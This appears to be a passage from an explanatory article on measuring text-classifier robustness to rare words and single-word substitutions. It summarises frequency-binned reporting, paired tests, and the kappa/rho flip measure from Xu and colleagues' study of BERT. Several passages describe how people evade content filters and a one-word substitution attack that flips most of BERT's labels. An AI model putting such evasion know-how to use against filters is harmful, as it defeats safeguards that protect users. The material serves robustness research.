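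This argument is correct when both conditions hold, but B's lead is so small that a slight change in either would reverse the ranking. The two classifiers would be equally accurate if rare-word texts made up 4.8% of the total instead of 4%. At 12%, A's accuracy is 90.8% and B's is 89.3%. The share could easily change by that much when someone applies a classifier trained on film reviews to book reviews, or when people start to use new slang.

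*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) shows how much a test score can depend on the mix of questions. The researchers tested language models on facts and counted how often each fact had occurred in training. In one version of the test, 80% of the questions were about facts that had occurred fewer than eight times, and in another, 80% were about facts that had occurred at least eight times. The same models were considerably more accurate on the second version.

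Errors are also rarely equally harmful. If an error on a rare-word text is more than 1.2 times as harmful as any other error, A is the better choice. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes banks that want a classifier to check a chatbot's replies for anything that might count as financial advice. Letting one such reply through could cost a bank far more than blocking a harmless one. But this difference favours A only if the more harmful errors are more common among rare-word texts. In the X-ray example, the more harmful errors fell in the weak slice, but nobody seems to have measured this for rare words.

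The assumption of a fixed mix is weakest when people are trying to get past a filter. A seller whose advertisement is blocked can reword it until it gets through, then reuse that wording every time. If rare words work, the share of rare-word texts among the seller's messages will rise towards 100%. A will catch 60% of those texts and B will catch 40%. The average score on ordinary messages does not predict how well a filter will do against such a seller.

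### Reporting by frequency

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy for each frequency bin alongside overall accuracy. Badhe and colleagues recommend this for tests of language models and note that public leaderboards rarely break down their results. Researchers who need a single number can average the bins with equal weight, which gives 77.5% for A and 68% for B. In *From Data to Knowledge*, a weighted score of this kind varied less than ordinary accuracy when the test's mix of examples changed, but it could be unreliable when a bin had few examples.

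Weighting the bins equally is as arbitrary as any other weighting, and the result is not an estimate of accuracy in use. Comparing bins also cannot establish that rare words cause the errors, because reviews with rare words may also be longer, more ironic or about more unusual films.

Paired substitutions address that problem by testing each text twice, once with a rare synonym and once with a frequent one. Suppose that, out of 400 texts, a classifier gets 50 right only with the frequent synonym and 10 right only with the rare one. Its accuracy is then 10 points higher with the frequent synonyms, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Two separate sets of 400 texts, with accuracies of 90% and 80%, would give a margin of 4.9 points. Pairing is more precise here because a text that is easy or hard in both versions does not affect the difference.

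The result depends on the quality of the synonyms, and it measures the effect of a swap, not how often people use such words. Multiplying the drop in accuracy by the share of affected texts gives an estimate of the effect on overall accuracy. A 10-point drop on 4% of texts lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

A worst-slice score is the lowest accuracy among the slices, which would be 60% for A and 40% for B. It suits uses where one bad failure matters more than many small ones. But it is very sensitive to chance when there are many small slices. If a classifier were 90% accurate on every kind of text and were tested on 50 separate slices of 40 texts, the worst slice would more often than not score below 80%. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum slice size and retesting the worst slice on new texts.

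### Measuring every word's power to change a label

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, propose a measure that does not depend on which words happen to be in the test set. They take every sentence that a classifier labels correctly and put a given word w in place of each of the sentence's words in turn. If any of these versions gets a wrong label, w can flip that sentence. The word's flip capability, κ (kappa), and the classifier's robustness, ρ (rho), are:

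κ(w) = sentences that w can flip / all correctly labelled sentences

ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary)

Testing every word in every position for BERT on AG News took 197 hours on a graphics processor, so Xu and colleagues also developed a faster method. It first tries the replacements it predicts are most likely to flip the classification, and stops after a long run of failures. Because it can miss flips, it gives an upper limit for ρ.

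In the full calculation for BERT, 95% of words could each flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the sentences in AG News and at least 12.4% of those in MR, the smaller dataset of film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR.

Xu and colleagues then trained BERT further on texts in which they had replaced one word, often with a word likely to cause an error. The table shows the estimated ρ on test sentences.

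| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, further training | ρ, standard training | ρ, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 94.3% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| MR | 87.7% | 87.5% | 77.2% | 83.1% |
| SST-2 | 80.6% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% | 93.7% | 71.4% | 92.5% |

On hate speech, the two versions of BERT differ by less than a point in accuracy but by 21 points in ρ. The slightly more accurate version is much easier to fool, and accuracy alone doesn't show this.

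A higher ρ is not always better, because the measure does not account for meaning. If "brilliant" replaces "dull" in a short review, the label should change, but ρ counts the change as a failure. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a perfect ρ, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

The score is also an average over words, so a word that people use every day has the same weight as one they use once a year, and a few powerful words hardly affect the total. On MR, the average κ is 16.2%, so even if the most powerful 0.1% of words could flip every sentence, they would account for only about 0.6% of all flips. The paper's figure of 49.4% is the share of MR sentences that such a word can flip. Chandler's article seems to misread this figure when it attributes almost half of all flips to these words.

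### Are the most powerful words rare?

The examples in the paper suggest that the words most able to flip a classifier's prediction are not rare. *Single Word Change is All You Need* lists "Linux" as able to flip 49% of the AG News sentences, and seven of the ten most powerful words for that dataset relate to technology. For film reviews, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never". "Linux" is presumably common in technology news, and "never" is common everywhere. Xu and colleagues do not report the words' frequencies, though, so the evidence is limited to a few familiar examples.

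The measure also leaves out the rarest words. It covers only about 20,000 whole words from BERT's vocabulary, and BERT's tokeniser splits most rare words into pieces, so "histrion" would probably never receive a score.

It makes sense that the most powerful words are familiar ones, because a word needs a strong association with the wrong label to push a sentence towards it, and a classifier learns strong associations from many examples. A rare synonym can also cause an error by replacing a word that supported the right label and adding little support of its own. High values of κ mostly reflect the first kind of error, so a classifier could do well on ρ and still fail when "insipid" replaces "dull".

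People who want to evade a filter may not need rare words, because some common words are also powerful. Xu and colleagues built an attack that replaces a single word with one of the 50 most powerful. With a check that the altered sentence stayed similar to the original, the attack changed BERT's label on 82.7% of the AG News texts and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. In samples of 100 altered texts from each dataset, human judges agreed that the original label still applied in 87% and 93% of their answers, respectively. Testing a filter only on rare words could miss this weakness.
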